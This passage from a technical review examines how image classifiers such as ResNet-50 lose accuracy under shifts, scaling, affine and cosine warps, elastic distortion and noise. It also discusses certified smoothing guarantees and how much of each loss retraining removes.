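Random crops show a network the same photograph in many positions during training. Azulay and Weiss argue that this makes the network ignore small shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. ImageNet photographs are very similar in composition. In almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, the dog's face fills the centre of the frame.

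To test this, researchers used ResNet-50's features to measure how similar each test photograph was to its ten closest training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the photographs with the most similar matches, but it did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for those with the least similar.

Size had a similar effect. With pictures about 220 pixels wide on the canvas, one-pixel changes altered roughly 10 per cent of predictions. With pictures about 100 pixels wide, the rate in the newer networks was about 30 per cent. An object at an unfamiliar size is thus harder to classify, and the prediction depends more on its position.

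### Why shrinking costs more than enlarging

ResNet-50 loses 16.6 points of accuracy when Maheshwari shrinks images to half size, but only 4.8 when he enlarges them to 1.5 times their size. Part of this gap arises because halving is a larger proportional change than enlarging by 1.5, whose true counterpart is shrinking to 0.67. By interpolation, shrinking to 0.67 lowers accuracy by about 5.5 points, close to the 4.8 for enlarging. The gap is wider at a factor of 1.75, where enlarging lowers accuracy by 8.0 points and shrinking to 0.57 lowers it by about 10.9.

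The training crops explain part of the remaining gap, according to Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. Training resizes a random crop to 224 pixels, and the test resizes the whole photograph to 256. If the photograph is square and the crop's side is σ times as long, with σ between 0.28 and 1, an object's size in the test relative to training is

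test size / training size = σ × 256/224.

On average, objects appear about 0.8 times as large in the test as they did in training. Training presents each object at between 0.9 and 3.1 times its ordinary test size. Enlarging a test picture 1.5 times keeps its objects well inside that range, but halving it puts them far outside. Other photographs contain smaller objects, so small dogs are not entirely new to the network, but they are rarer.

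Touvron and colleagues checked the role of the crops by training another ResNet-50 with crops of a fixed size. They then tested both networks, which had trained on 224-pixel inputs, on whole pictures at different resolutions. Changing the resolution changes the size of the objects in pixels without cutting anything off or adding a border.

| Test resolution | Random resized crops | Fixed-size crops |
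|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 65.4 | 63.5 |
| 224 pixels | 77.0 | 74.6 |
| 384 pixels | 77.7 | 71.7 |

At 384 pixels, objects appear 1.7 times as large. The network trained on varied sizes gains 0.7 points of accuracy, while the other network loses 2.9. At 128 pixels, the two networks lose almost the same amount, 11.6 and 11.1 points. The standard training crops protect against enlargement but not shrinking.

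Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects appear 1.3 times as large and ResNet-50 scores 78.4 per cent. In Maheshwari's test, enlargement lowers accuracy, but his enlarged pictures lose their outer parts, whereas the 288-pixel ones keep everything and contain more real detail. The missing surroundings cause most of the drop in his test, and the larger objects may even help.

### Lost detail or unfamiliar size?

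Shrinking a picture destroys detail and also makes its objects smaller than those the network was trained on. The cross-tests by Touvron and colleagues come close to separating these two effects. If a network trained on small pictures can classify them, the pictures still contain enough information, so the failure of a network trained on larger ones must come from the mismatch in object size.

| Test resolution | Trained at 224 pixels | Trained at the test resolution |
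|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 128 pixels | 65.4 | 73.3 |
| 64 pixels | 29.4 | 63.2 |

Shrinking images from 224 to 128 pixels lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 11.6 points. A network trained at 128 pixels scores only 3.7 points below the full-resolution score, which is a reasonable estimate of the loss due to missing detail. The other 7.9 points come from the mismatch between training and test sizes. At 64 pixels, missing detail accounts for 13.8 points and the mismatch for 33.8. The mismatch causes about 70 per cent of the loss at both sizes.

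The mismatch affects both the averages computed from the final grid and the size at which objects appear. A 64-pixel input leaves a final grid of 2 by 2 positions instead of 7 by 7, so each average is taken over 4 values rather than 49 and is more erratic. The share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5 to 29.8 per cent. Adjusting only the last layers to the new resolution recovers 12.3 of the 33.8 points lost at 64 pixels and 2.3 of the 7.9 lost at 128. Most of the remaining loss is presumably due to the small objects themselves, which earlier layers would have to learn to recognise.

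Maheshwari places the shrunken pictures in a full-sized frame, which keeps the 7 by 7 grid but adds a blank border. Accuracy still falls about as much as it does with smaller inputs. Shrinking to 0.57 of full size, equivalent to 128 pixels, lowers accuracy by 10.9 points in his test and 11.6 in theirs. Shrinking to 0.29, equivalent to 64 pixels, lowers it by about 54 and 48 points. Either the border does little harm until the picture is tiny, or it happens to do about as much harm as the smaller grid.

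Strides also make accuracy fluctuate with small changes in image size. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test resolution one pixel at a time, accuracy climbed overall but dropped at multiples of 32, where the final grid changes size. The largest drop came just after 256 pixels. A severity curve drawn at ten widely spaced sizes hides these fluctuations.

### Do more accurate classifiers tolerate smaller images?

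Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, compared how 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven design families cope with shrinking. For each model, the study looks for the smallest scale s at which the model keeps a set share τ of its full-size accuracy:

S = smallest s with A(s)/A(1) ≥ τ.

A smaller S means greater tolerance. Across the 20 models, S and clean accuracy have a correlation of −0.89, and the fitted line is

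S = 1.639 − 1.282 × clean accuracy.

A classifier with 76 per cent accuracy would need images at about 0.66 of full size, and one with 84 per cent would need 0.56. Once the formula includes clean accuracy, adding the number of parameters improves its predictions almost not at all. The correlation stayed between −0.86 and −0.91 when Kirupakaran removed any single model.

The paper gives neither a value for τ nor the method used to shrink the images. The network may have received a smaller input or a shrunken picture on a full-sized canvas, and the picture may or may not have been smoothed beforehand. On Maheshwari's curve, ResNet-50 keeps about 92 per cent of its accuracy at a scale of 0.66, so τ may have been around 0.9 if the methods were similar, but this is only a guess. Without the actual value, these scales cannot be compared with other results.

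The definition of S alone would produce some correlation with clean accuracy. With τ = 0.9, a model with 84 per cent clean accuracy can lose 8.4 points before it crosses the threshold, while a model with 70 per cent can lose only 7. If both lost points at ResNet-50's rate, their values of S would differ by about 0.03. The fitted line gives a difference of 0.18, so most of the relationship must have another cause. Better training is a plausible one, since the newer ResNet-50 weights in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* used the same design as the old ones but had higher clean accuracy and much higher accuracy on shrunken pictures.

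The study's conclusions about individual models are less reliable because they contradict its own definition of the residual. Kirupakaran defines each model's residual as the observed S minus the S predicted by the line, so a positive residual should mean that the model needs larger images than its accuracy suggests. Kirupakaran instead interprets a positive residual as greater tolerance than expected, and therefore singles out Swin-T, a transformer with a residual of +0.057, as the most tolerant model for its accuracy. Under the paper's definition, Swin-T is the least tolerant for its accuracy, and MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network with a residual of −0.055, is the most tolerant. This inconsistency does not affect the correlation between accuracy and scale.

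## What happens when a warp has more free parameters, as in affine maps and cosine waves?

An object usually shifts, turns, changes size and skews a little between two handheld photographs taken from slightly different spots. An affine map describes most of that change with six coefficients, and a small DCT warp adds some bending with eight. Both are more realistic than a pure rotation or shift, but a single number for their strength combines several changes. Few researchers have tested ordinary classifiers on them.

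### What a coefficient of 0.1 does

In coordinates from −1 to 1, a displacement of 0.1 is 5 per cent of the frame's width, or 1.4 pixels on MNIST, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 on a 224-pixel image. The effect of a coefficient of 0.1 depends on its place in the affine displacement, which is ax + by + e horizontally and cx + dy + f vertically:

- e = 0.1 moves every pixel by that distance.
- a = 0.1 moves pixels at the left and right edges by that distance and leaves the centre in place, which squeezes the picture to 91 per cent of its width.
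- b = 0.1 slides the top and bottom rows by that distance in opposite directions, so vertical lines lean by 5.7 degrees.
- b = −0.1 and c = 0.1 together turn the picture by 5.7 degrees.

Suppose an experimenter draws all six coefficients independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The four that multiply x or y together determine four changes to the picture. The average of a and d changes its size, and half of c − b is the angle it turns, in radians. Half of a − d stretches it along one axis while squeezing it along the other, and half of b + c does the same along the diagonals. Each has a standard deviation of 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. A typical draw therefore turns the picture by 4 degrees, resizes it by 7 per cent, stretches it by 7 per cent in two ways, and shifts it by 7 per cent of its width.

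A random affine map drawn this way produces a root-mean-square displacement of about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel image. Translation accounts for 60 per cent of the squared displacement, and the other four changes account for 10 per cent each.

In Maheshwari's tests, ResNet-50 loses roughly half a point of accuracy each to a 4-degree turn, a 7 per cent reduction in size and a 7 per cent shift. These losses add up to about 1.5 points, not counting the stretches. The combined loss may be larger, because turns and shifts together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

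The usual severity measure for an affine map is the length of its coefficient vector, which equals 2√2 sin(θ/2) for a pure rotation by angle θ and √2|α − 1| for pure scaling by a factor α. For two limits on this length, the table shows the largest allowed amount of each simple change and how many accuracy points ResNet-50 loses at that setting, interpolated from Maheshwari's results.

| Change | Limit at length 0.3 | Loss | Limit at length 0.6 | Loss |
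|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 15% of width | 1.8 | 30% of width | 8.4 |
| Rotation | 12° | 2.3 | 25° | 6.5 |
| Shrinking | to 0.82 | 1.6 | to 0.70 | 4.0 |
| Enlarging | to 1.27 | 2.3 | to 1.74 | 7.8 |

At a length of 0.3, the different changes lower accuracy by similar amounts, so length is a fairly good measure of severity for mild changes. At 0.6, a shift lowers accuracy twice as much as shrinking does. An affine severity curve therefore depends more on the mix of changes as strength grows.

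### What a cosine warp adds

In a 2 by 2 DCT warp, the constant term is a shift, and the two terms with a single cosine are close to the linear terms of an affine map, because a straight line accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation in half a cosine wave. A 10-degree rotation of a 224-pixel image moves pixels by 16 on average, and the DCT warp that best approximates it is off by about 2 pixels on average. Near the edges, the error in each direction grows to almost 4 pixels.

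The product term, D sin(πx/2) sin(πy/2), has no affine counterpart. Applied horizontally, it stretches the top or bottom half of the picture and squeezes the other, so a square becomes roughly a trapezium, much as a tall building seems to narrow when photographed from its foot. Six of the eight coefficients nearly reproduce the affine maps, and the other two add this distortion.

Larger windows add shorter waves. A 3 by 3 window has 18 coefficients and includes waves that complete a full cycle across the frame. These waves can stretch the picture on one side of the centre and squeeze it on the other. An 8 by 8 window has 128 coefficients and includes waves of up to three and a half cycles.

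A fast wave also distorts the picture more than a slow one of the same height. If a wave with index j displaces pixels by up to h along its own direction, the displacement changes by up to πjh/2 per unit of distance. The picture folds over itself once this rate exceeds 1. The slowest wave can reach a height of 0.64, almost a third of the frame, before this happens. With j = 7, the limit is 0.09, or 10 pixels on a 224-pixel image.

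### How DeformRS guarantees a prediction

Alfarra and colleagues provide the only accuracy curves for general affine maps and DCT warps on all or most of the standard datasets. They use randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with the average of its answers over many randomly altered inputs. They add the randomness to the parameters of the deformation, whereas most earlier work on smoothing added it to pixel brightness.

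For each test image, the method draws random coefficients, deforms the image with them, runs the network and repeats. Let p_A be the average probability of the leading class and p_B that of the runner-up. If the random coefficients come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the averaged prediction cannot change under any deformation whose coefficient vector ξ satisfies

‖ξ‖ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

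where ‖ξ‖ is the vector's length and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For rotation and scaling, they draw the parameter evenly between −λ and λ, and the limit becomes λ(p_A − p_B).

The guarantee holds because a small deformation barely changes which random images the method is likely to draw, so their average changes only slightly. With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.256. A 10-degree rotation has length 0.247, so the guarantee covers it and every other affine map of that length.

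An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius R if the averaged classifier labels it correctly with a limit of at least R. The guarantee is statistical because Alfarra and colleagues estimate a lower bound on p_A from 100,000 random draws per image, accepting a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

The number of draws also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 draws give the same class, the method's lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. On CIFAR-10, the affine network with σ = 0.1 has a certified accuracy of 66 per cent at radius 0.3 and zero at 0.4. The accuracy drops to zero because 0.4 is above the limit of about 0.38, which doesn't mean the network fails on every image at that radius.

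### The certified results

The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of the best network at each limit. Some scaling limits and all the coefficient lengths mean different things, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Deformation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation within 10° | 91.8 | 39.0 |
| Scaling within 20% (ImageNet 15%) | 90.3 | 42.8 |
| Shift within 5 pixels | 88.8 | 48.2 |
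| Affine, length 0.1 | 90.5 | 36.6 |
| Affine, length 0.2 | 85.5 | 21.2 |
| DCT warp, length 0.1 | 83.2 | |
| DCT warp, length 0.2 | 69.5 | |

The DCT figure at 0.2 is uncertain. The main text of *DeformRS* gives 80 per cent for CIFAR-10 at that radius, but its appendix lists results for six values of σ, and the best is 69.5 per cent. The appendix is probably right, since the other CIFAR-10 affine results in the text agree with it. On MNIST, the text and appendix agree at roughly 90 per cent.

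Alfarra and colleagues trained every network in the table on images deformed at random from the family under test. They trained ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50s for ImageNet. This training and the averaging together have a large effect. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has a certified accuracy of 87.8 per cent for all rotations within 30 degrees. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues tested classified only 24.7 per cent of images correctly at every tested angle in that range. The curves therefore don't show how accuracy falls with severity in a classifier without this training and averaging.

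The ImageNet figures are misleading in the other direction. A network that reaches 39.0 per cent for rotations within 10 degrees scores only 40.0 per cent at a radius of zero, where the guarantee covers no rotation. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76 per cent on clean images. Extending the guarantee to 10 degrees therefore accounts for only one point of the gap between 76 and 39, and the training and averaging account for the rest. Alfarra and colleagues attribute their weak ImageNet result on shifts to poor training.

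The radii also can't be compared across families. Five pixels is 16 per cent of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but 2 per cent of an ImageNet one. An affine length of 0.2 allows a rotation of up to 8 degrees, but also shears and shifts that a rotation test leaves out. The DCT results are lower than the affine ones at the same length, which might mean that the twist is harmful, but might equally reflect how the software scales its cosine waves. A different scaling constant would make the same coefficient move pixels further, and *DeformRS* doesn't specify that constant clearly enough to tell which explanation is right.

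### Rotation, scaling and shift together

An affine guarantee can cover several changes at once. Alfarra and colleagues consider a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a scaling factor α between 0.8 and 1.2, and a shift (t₁, t₂) with t₁² + t₂² ≤ 0.1, which is about 5 pixels on CIFAR-10. The squared length of the combined map is

2 + 2α² − 4α cos θ + t₁² + t₂² = 2(α − 1)² + 4α(1 − cos θ) + t₁² + t₂².

The largest value occurs at α = 1.2 and θ = 10 degrees, where the scaling term is 0.080, the rotation term is 0.073 and the shift term is 0.100. They add up to 0.253, and the square root gives a radius of 0.503. At that radius, the certified accuracy is 50.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 79.8 per cent on MNIST.

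The combined figure is far below the three separate CIFAR-10 guarantees, which were all around 90 per cent, and much of the fall comes from how broad the combined guarantee is. A radius of 0.503 also covers distortions outside the example, including a pure rotation of 20 degrees, a shift of a quarter of the frame and a strong shear. The network may well classify far more than half the images correctly under every combination in the example. A milder example, with a shear of up to 2 per cent and a rotation of up to 2 degrees, needs a radius of only 0.065, and the certified accuracy at that radius is 91.3 per cent on CIFAR-10.

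Alfarra and colleagues also test the extreme case, in which every pixel moves independently. On CIFAR-10 this gives the displacement field 2,048 parameters. Their appendix reports certified accuracy of 69.5 per cent at a radius of 2 pixels. This guarantee covers every kind of warp, but only at strengths too small to see, because the radius measures the length of the whole field. Spread evenly over 1,024 pixels, a radius of 2 allows each one to move by about 0.06 pixels. Shifting the whole picture by 2 pixels would take a radius of 64.

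### Untreated networks under random affine maps

There is much less evidence for ordinary networks. The closest result to a severity curve for combined affine maps comes from *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016), which tested small convolutional networks on MNIST. Fawzi and Frossard drew all six coefficients at random, centred on the values that leave the picture unchanged, with a spread chosen to penalise large changes in its appearance. They averaged the probability that a network assigned to the correct digit over 1,000 images and 1,000 random maps.

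| Network | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Both networks misclassify only about 1.2 per cent of clean digits. The medium maps are 1.4 times as strong as the mild ones, and the severe maps are 3.2 times as strong. Going from mild to medium maps raises the smaller network's missing probability from 0.10 to 0.24, so the decline steepens quickly, as it does for large shifts and shrinking. However, these scores measure confidence, which can fall without changing the predicted digit. The networks are also tiny by current standards, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the numbers.

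Fawzi and Frossard also tested four ImageNet networks on piecewise affine warps, which divide the image into cells and give each cell its own affine map while keeping neighbouring movements similar. The average confidence in the correct class was 0.62 for the shallowest network and between 0.67 and 0.68 for VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. They interpreted this as weak robustness, but they don't give the confidence on undistorted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that VGG-19 classifies 72.4 per cent of clean ImageNet images correctly, so 0.68 may be a small loss.

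Some errors were easy to understand. When a warp distorted a white wolf's nose, the networks classified the wolf as an arctic fox or a Samoyed. Other errors were harder to understand, such as a lampshade classified as a sea slug after a fairly small warp.

Papers on "affine robustness" often test one change at a time. Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022), in *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, rotated, shifted and resized images separately, never in combination. They had also trained their baseline networks on all three changes. Shear gets even less attention. Hendrycks and Dietterich include it in an extra test that distorts a picture a little more in each frame of a short sequence, and report that AlexNet's prediction changes between neighbouring frames 10.7 per cent of the time. The figure is 13.1 per cent for rotation and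 11.0 per cent for translation, but a step of shear may not be as strong as a step of rotation.

### Elastic distortion

ImageNet-C includes an elastic distortion, which is like a random DCT warp with many more waves. Averaged over the five levels, ResNet-50's error is about 55 per cent, which is 85 per cent of AlexNet's 64.6 per cent. ResNet-50's accuracy therefore falls from 76 to 45 per cent, a loss of 31 points, compared with 47 for Gaussian noise.

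AlexNet loses only 21 points to the same distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the points each network loses, and by that measure ResNet-50 does worse relative to AlexNet here than on any other corruption in the benchmark. As a share of clean accuracy, the two losses are similar, at 37 per cent for AlexNet and 41 per cent for ResNet-50. Between 2012 and 2015, better training and deeper networks raised accuracy on warped pictures but did not reduce the loss from warping.

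The five levels do not show increasing severity of a single kind of warp. The Python library yamle includes a version of the benchmark's code adapted to other image sizes, and this version applies a random affine map before the elastic field. The table gives typical values for a 224-pixel image, calculated from that code's settings. The smoothing width indicates how far apart two pixels must be before they move independently.

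| Level | Turn | Shift in each direction | Elastic movement | Smoothing width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 9 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 157 pixels |
| 2 | 10° | 18 pixels | 4.1 pixels | 18 pixels |
| 3 | 1° | 2 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| 4 | 1° | 2 pixels | 1.1 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| 5 | 1° | 2 pixels | 2.0 pixels | 2.2 pixels |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly shift, turn, resize and shear the picture. From level 3 onwards the affine part almost vanishes and most of the distortion is a fine jitter. At level 5 the displacements of neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.6 pixels, enough to fold the picture in many places and scramble its texture. ResNet-50 loses only a few points to rotations and shifts like those at levels 1 and 2 when they occur alone, so the jitter probably causes much of the 31-point loss. The result is therefore poor evidence about smooth warps such as the 2 by 2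 DCT family.

Other elastic tests give much smaller losses because researchers choose the strength of the warp. *Built-in Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness* (Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders, 2021) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 falls from 92.5 per cent to 87.2 and 82.2 per cent under two strengths of elastic warp. The researchers chose those strengths to produce losses of about 5 and 10 points, so the losses don't measure how sensitive the network is. The experiment is more useful for comparing networks. A version whose first layer applies each filter in several slightly turned and resized forms scored 85.6 per cent under the stronger warp, 3.3 points higher than the standard network, but it was already 2 points better on clean images.

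Large pretrained models seem to tolerate mild elastic warps fairly well. In Liu and colleagues' tests of CLIP and DINOv2, an elastic perturbation lowered accuracy by 4.8 and 4.5 points on tasks where the models started above 90 per cent. The vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost more than 20 points under a strong elastic warp. Given this range, the label "elastic" means little without the size of the movement and the distance over which it varies.

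No published study appears to report an untreated classifier's accuracy under random DCT warps of rising strength. A 2 by 2 warp with small coefficients should reduce accuracy about as much as an affine map that moves pixels equally far, since the two displacement fields are nearly the same. Petrini and colleagues' results on mild smooth warps also suggest that accuracy falls slowly at first. How steeply it falls under stronger warps is unknown.

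### Random warps and chosen warps

Extra parameters widen the gap between a random warp and the most damaging one. If a classifier's score varies linearly with a warp's n parameters, a random change to them typically moves the score 1/√n as far as the worst change of the same length. That fraction is 35 per cent for a small DCT warp with eight parameters and 0.3 per cent for a free displacement field on a 224-pixel image, which has 100,352.

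*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) exploits this gap. Its algorithm approximates the difference between two class scores as a linear function of the displacement field and solves for a small field that would bring the difference to zero. After optionally smoothing the field, it deforms the image and repeats the process until the predicted class changes. Alfarra and colleagues cite the work as evidence that warps too small to notice can cause errors. Such examples are weak evidence of average accuracy because random warps of the same size would almost always leave the predicted class unchanged.

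*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) searches within families of transformations that have only a few parameters. Its algorithm, ManiFool, repeatedly steps towards the boundary between two classes and then returns to the nearest transformation in the family. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), it measures robustness by the geodesic distance between transformations, which is the length of the shortest path between them within the family. This avoids adding degrees to fractions of the image width, but it gives the size of the smallest harmful transformation for each image rather than accuracy at a set severity.

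## Which losses can training remove, and which invariances are missing by default?

When accuracy falls on distorted images, either the classifier failed to use the information in them or the distortion removed it. Only the first kind of loss shows that the classifier lacks an invariance. ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 4.7 per cent of photographs shrunk to a fifth of their size, but at that size many of them probably lack the detail needed to tell one breed of dog from another.

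### Does the distorted image still hold the answer?

A distortion removes no information if a program that has its parameters can recover the original image exactly. A quarter turn of a square image meets this test, which made it a useful control for blur and cropping. But a classifier doesn't receive the parameters. Someone who knows that a digit is upside down can tell whether it is a 6 or a 9, but the picture alone may not be enough.

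Human performance is another way to check whether a distorted image still contains enough information to identify the object. If people can still name the object, the information is there, but it may also be there when they can't, since the best models now match or beat people on many distortions.

The most informative check is to retrain the same kind of network on distorted images and test it on new ones. Let A(0) be the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images, A(s) its accuracy at severity s, and R(s) the retrained network's accuracy at that severity. Then

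A(0) − A(s) = [A(0) − R(s)] + [R(s) − A(s)].

The term R(s) − A(s) is the part of the loss that training removes, so missing information can't have caused it. The term A(0) − R(s) is an upper limit on the damage from missing information, because better training might have raised R(s) further. In Touvron and colleagues' results for photographs shrunk to 128 pixels, retraining removes 7.9 of the 11.6 points lost and leaves 3.7.

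### Retraining on turns and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues retrained their networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 per cent, the same range they used for testing. The simplest version applied a random rotation and shift to every training image. "Worst-of-10" training tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each image and trained the network on the one with the highest loss. They also tested networks trained against small pixel changes chosen to cause errors, the standard defence against adversarial images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

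| Training | Clean | Random turn | Worst turn | Random shift | Random turn and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 88.5 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random turns and shifts | 90.0 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.3 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small pixel changes | 80.2 | 62.9 | 21.0 | 78.2 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 73.2 | 63.4 |
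| ImageNet, random turns and shifts | 66.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.7 | 61.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |

On CIFAR-10, training on random rotations and translations removes nearly all of the average accuracy loss they cause. Accuracy under random rotations rises from 75.4 to 91.1 per cent, within two points of the ordinary network's score on clean images. The rotated images therefore still contained the information needed to classify them, but the ordinary network was not invariant to rotation.

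On ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy under random rotations by only 1.4 points and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 10 points. The retrained network scored higher on rotated photographs than on upright ones. Part of the reason may be that it had trained almost entirely on pictures with black corners, so photographs without them were unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because worst-of-10 training also alters every picture and left clean accuracy unchanged.

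Worst-of-10 training reduced the ImageNet accuracy lost to random rotations from 8.1 to 2.4 points, and the accuracy lost to combined rotations and shifts from 12.6 to 2.9. Training can therefore remove at least three quarters of the combined loss. The random-augmentation result alone might have suggested that rotated ImageNet photographs are inherently harder to classify. Training took about six times as much computation. Widening the rotation range to 40 degrees lowered ImageNet accuracy under rotations of up to 30 degrees to 72.0 per cent.

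The worst angle still lowers the accuracy of the best retrained ImageNet network by 15 points. Engstrom and colleagues recovered a little more accuracy at test time by classifying several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each image and taking the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, this raised accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift from 31 to 56 per cent on ImageNet and from 3 to 82 per cent on CIFAR-10.

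Training against small pixel changes gave no protection against rotation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way loses 17.4 points of accuracy under random rotations, and the ordinary network loses 17.3. On MNIST, this training lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found much the same on a corrupted version of MNIST. A network trained against small pixel changes scored 92 per cent on rotated digits, the same as the ordinary network, and did slightly worse on shifted, resized and sheared ones. Learning to tolerate changed brightness values does not seem to help a network tolerate moved pixels.

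### How much of the noise loss does training remove?

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. They trained one network with a fixed σ of 0.5 and another with σ drawn from the five ImageNet-C levels, so that its training noise matched the Gaussian noise in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels of each corruption. Shot noise grows with a pixel's brightness, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

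| Test images | Ordinary | Trained at σ = 0.5 | Trained at the test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 65 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 33 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 41 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 37 |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 50 | 48 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 45 |
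| Low contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 |

Training on matched noise recovers 38 of the 47 points of accuracy lost to Gaussian noise, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 9 points of the average loss over these noise levels, although it may explain more at the strongest level.

It also took more noise to make the classifier misclassify a typical image. Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each image until the classifier made an error, then recorded the Euclidean distance from the original. The median distance rose from 39 for the ordinary network to 75 for the network trained at σ = 0.5. Dividing by 388, as before, gives effective noise levels of 0.10 and 0.19. They then trained a classifier while a second network kept adjusting the noise distribution to cause errors. The median distance for this classifier was 137, an effective noise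 level of 0.35.

### Does noise training carry over to other distortions?

In the table, the benefit carries over almost completely to other kinds of noise but only weakly to blur. A separate network trained only on speckle noise gives cleaner evidence, because speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a random factor, is not among the 15 test corruptions. This network's accuracy was 55 per cent under Gaussian noise and 49 per cent under impulse noise, about 25 points above the ordinary network in both cases.

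An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise scored close to chance under uniform noise, in which every value within fixed limits is equally likely, and the reverse was also true. Even a network trained on eight distortions, including one of these two noises, scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the other, compared with 6 per cent for guessing and over 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

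Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to noise strength, since Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. The settings support this. Geirhos and colleagues reduced each picture to 30 per cent contrast before adding uniform noise. At one of their middle levels, the noise ranged from −0.35 to 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.20. Because the contrast was reduced, this is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.67 on a full-contrast photograph. Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network and kept half of each batch clean, and they got worse results when they trained from scratch.

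A short calculation shows why weak noises should be interchangeable. Let L be the network's loss on an image, and add an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to each pixel value Iᵢ. For small σ, the average loss is approximately

L + (σ²/2) Σ ∂²L/∂Iᵢ².

The first-order terms vanish because the noise averages to zero, and the cross terms vanish because the noise is independent across pixels. The extra term penalises a loss that curves sharply as pixel values change. It depends on the noise only through its variance, so weak Gaussian and weak uniform noise of equal variance have the same effect on training. With strong noise the approximation fails, and the network can adapt to the particular distribution. The weak-noise argument is only part of the explanation, because noise with σ = 0.5 is not weak and its benefits still carried over.

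*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives this curvature term for Gaussian noise and tests a different schedule, in which networks train on clean images for several passes through the data, then on noisy images for one pass, and repeat the cycle. On CIFAR-100, intermittent Gaussian noise lowered the average error on corrupted images from 52.6 to 47.5 per cent, and from 47.1 to 43.2 per cent when noise corruptions were excluded. Error on clean images also fell by 0.8 points. AugMix alone had a much lower error on corrupted images, 36.9 per cent, and adding the intermittent noise reduced it to 35.3 per cent.

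The ImageNet gains are smaller and harder to trust. For ViT-B/16, intermittent Gaussian noise lowered the average error under corruption by 3.4 points. For ResNet-50, impulse noise worked better than Gaussian noise but lowered the error by only 1.8 points, from 89.1 to 87.3 per cent. The starting error of 89.1 per cent means only 11 per cent accuracy, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested averages 39 per cent accuracy on the same benchmark. Wiemann and colleagues' set-up must differ from the usual test in some way, so their results are better evidence that intermittent noise helps than of how much it helps.

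Training on a distortion can also carry over to some variants of it and not others. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks generalised to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

### Changes of size, shears and warps

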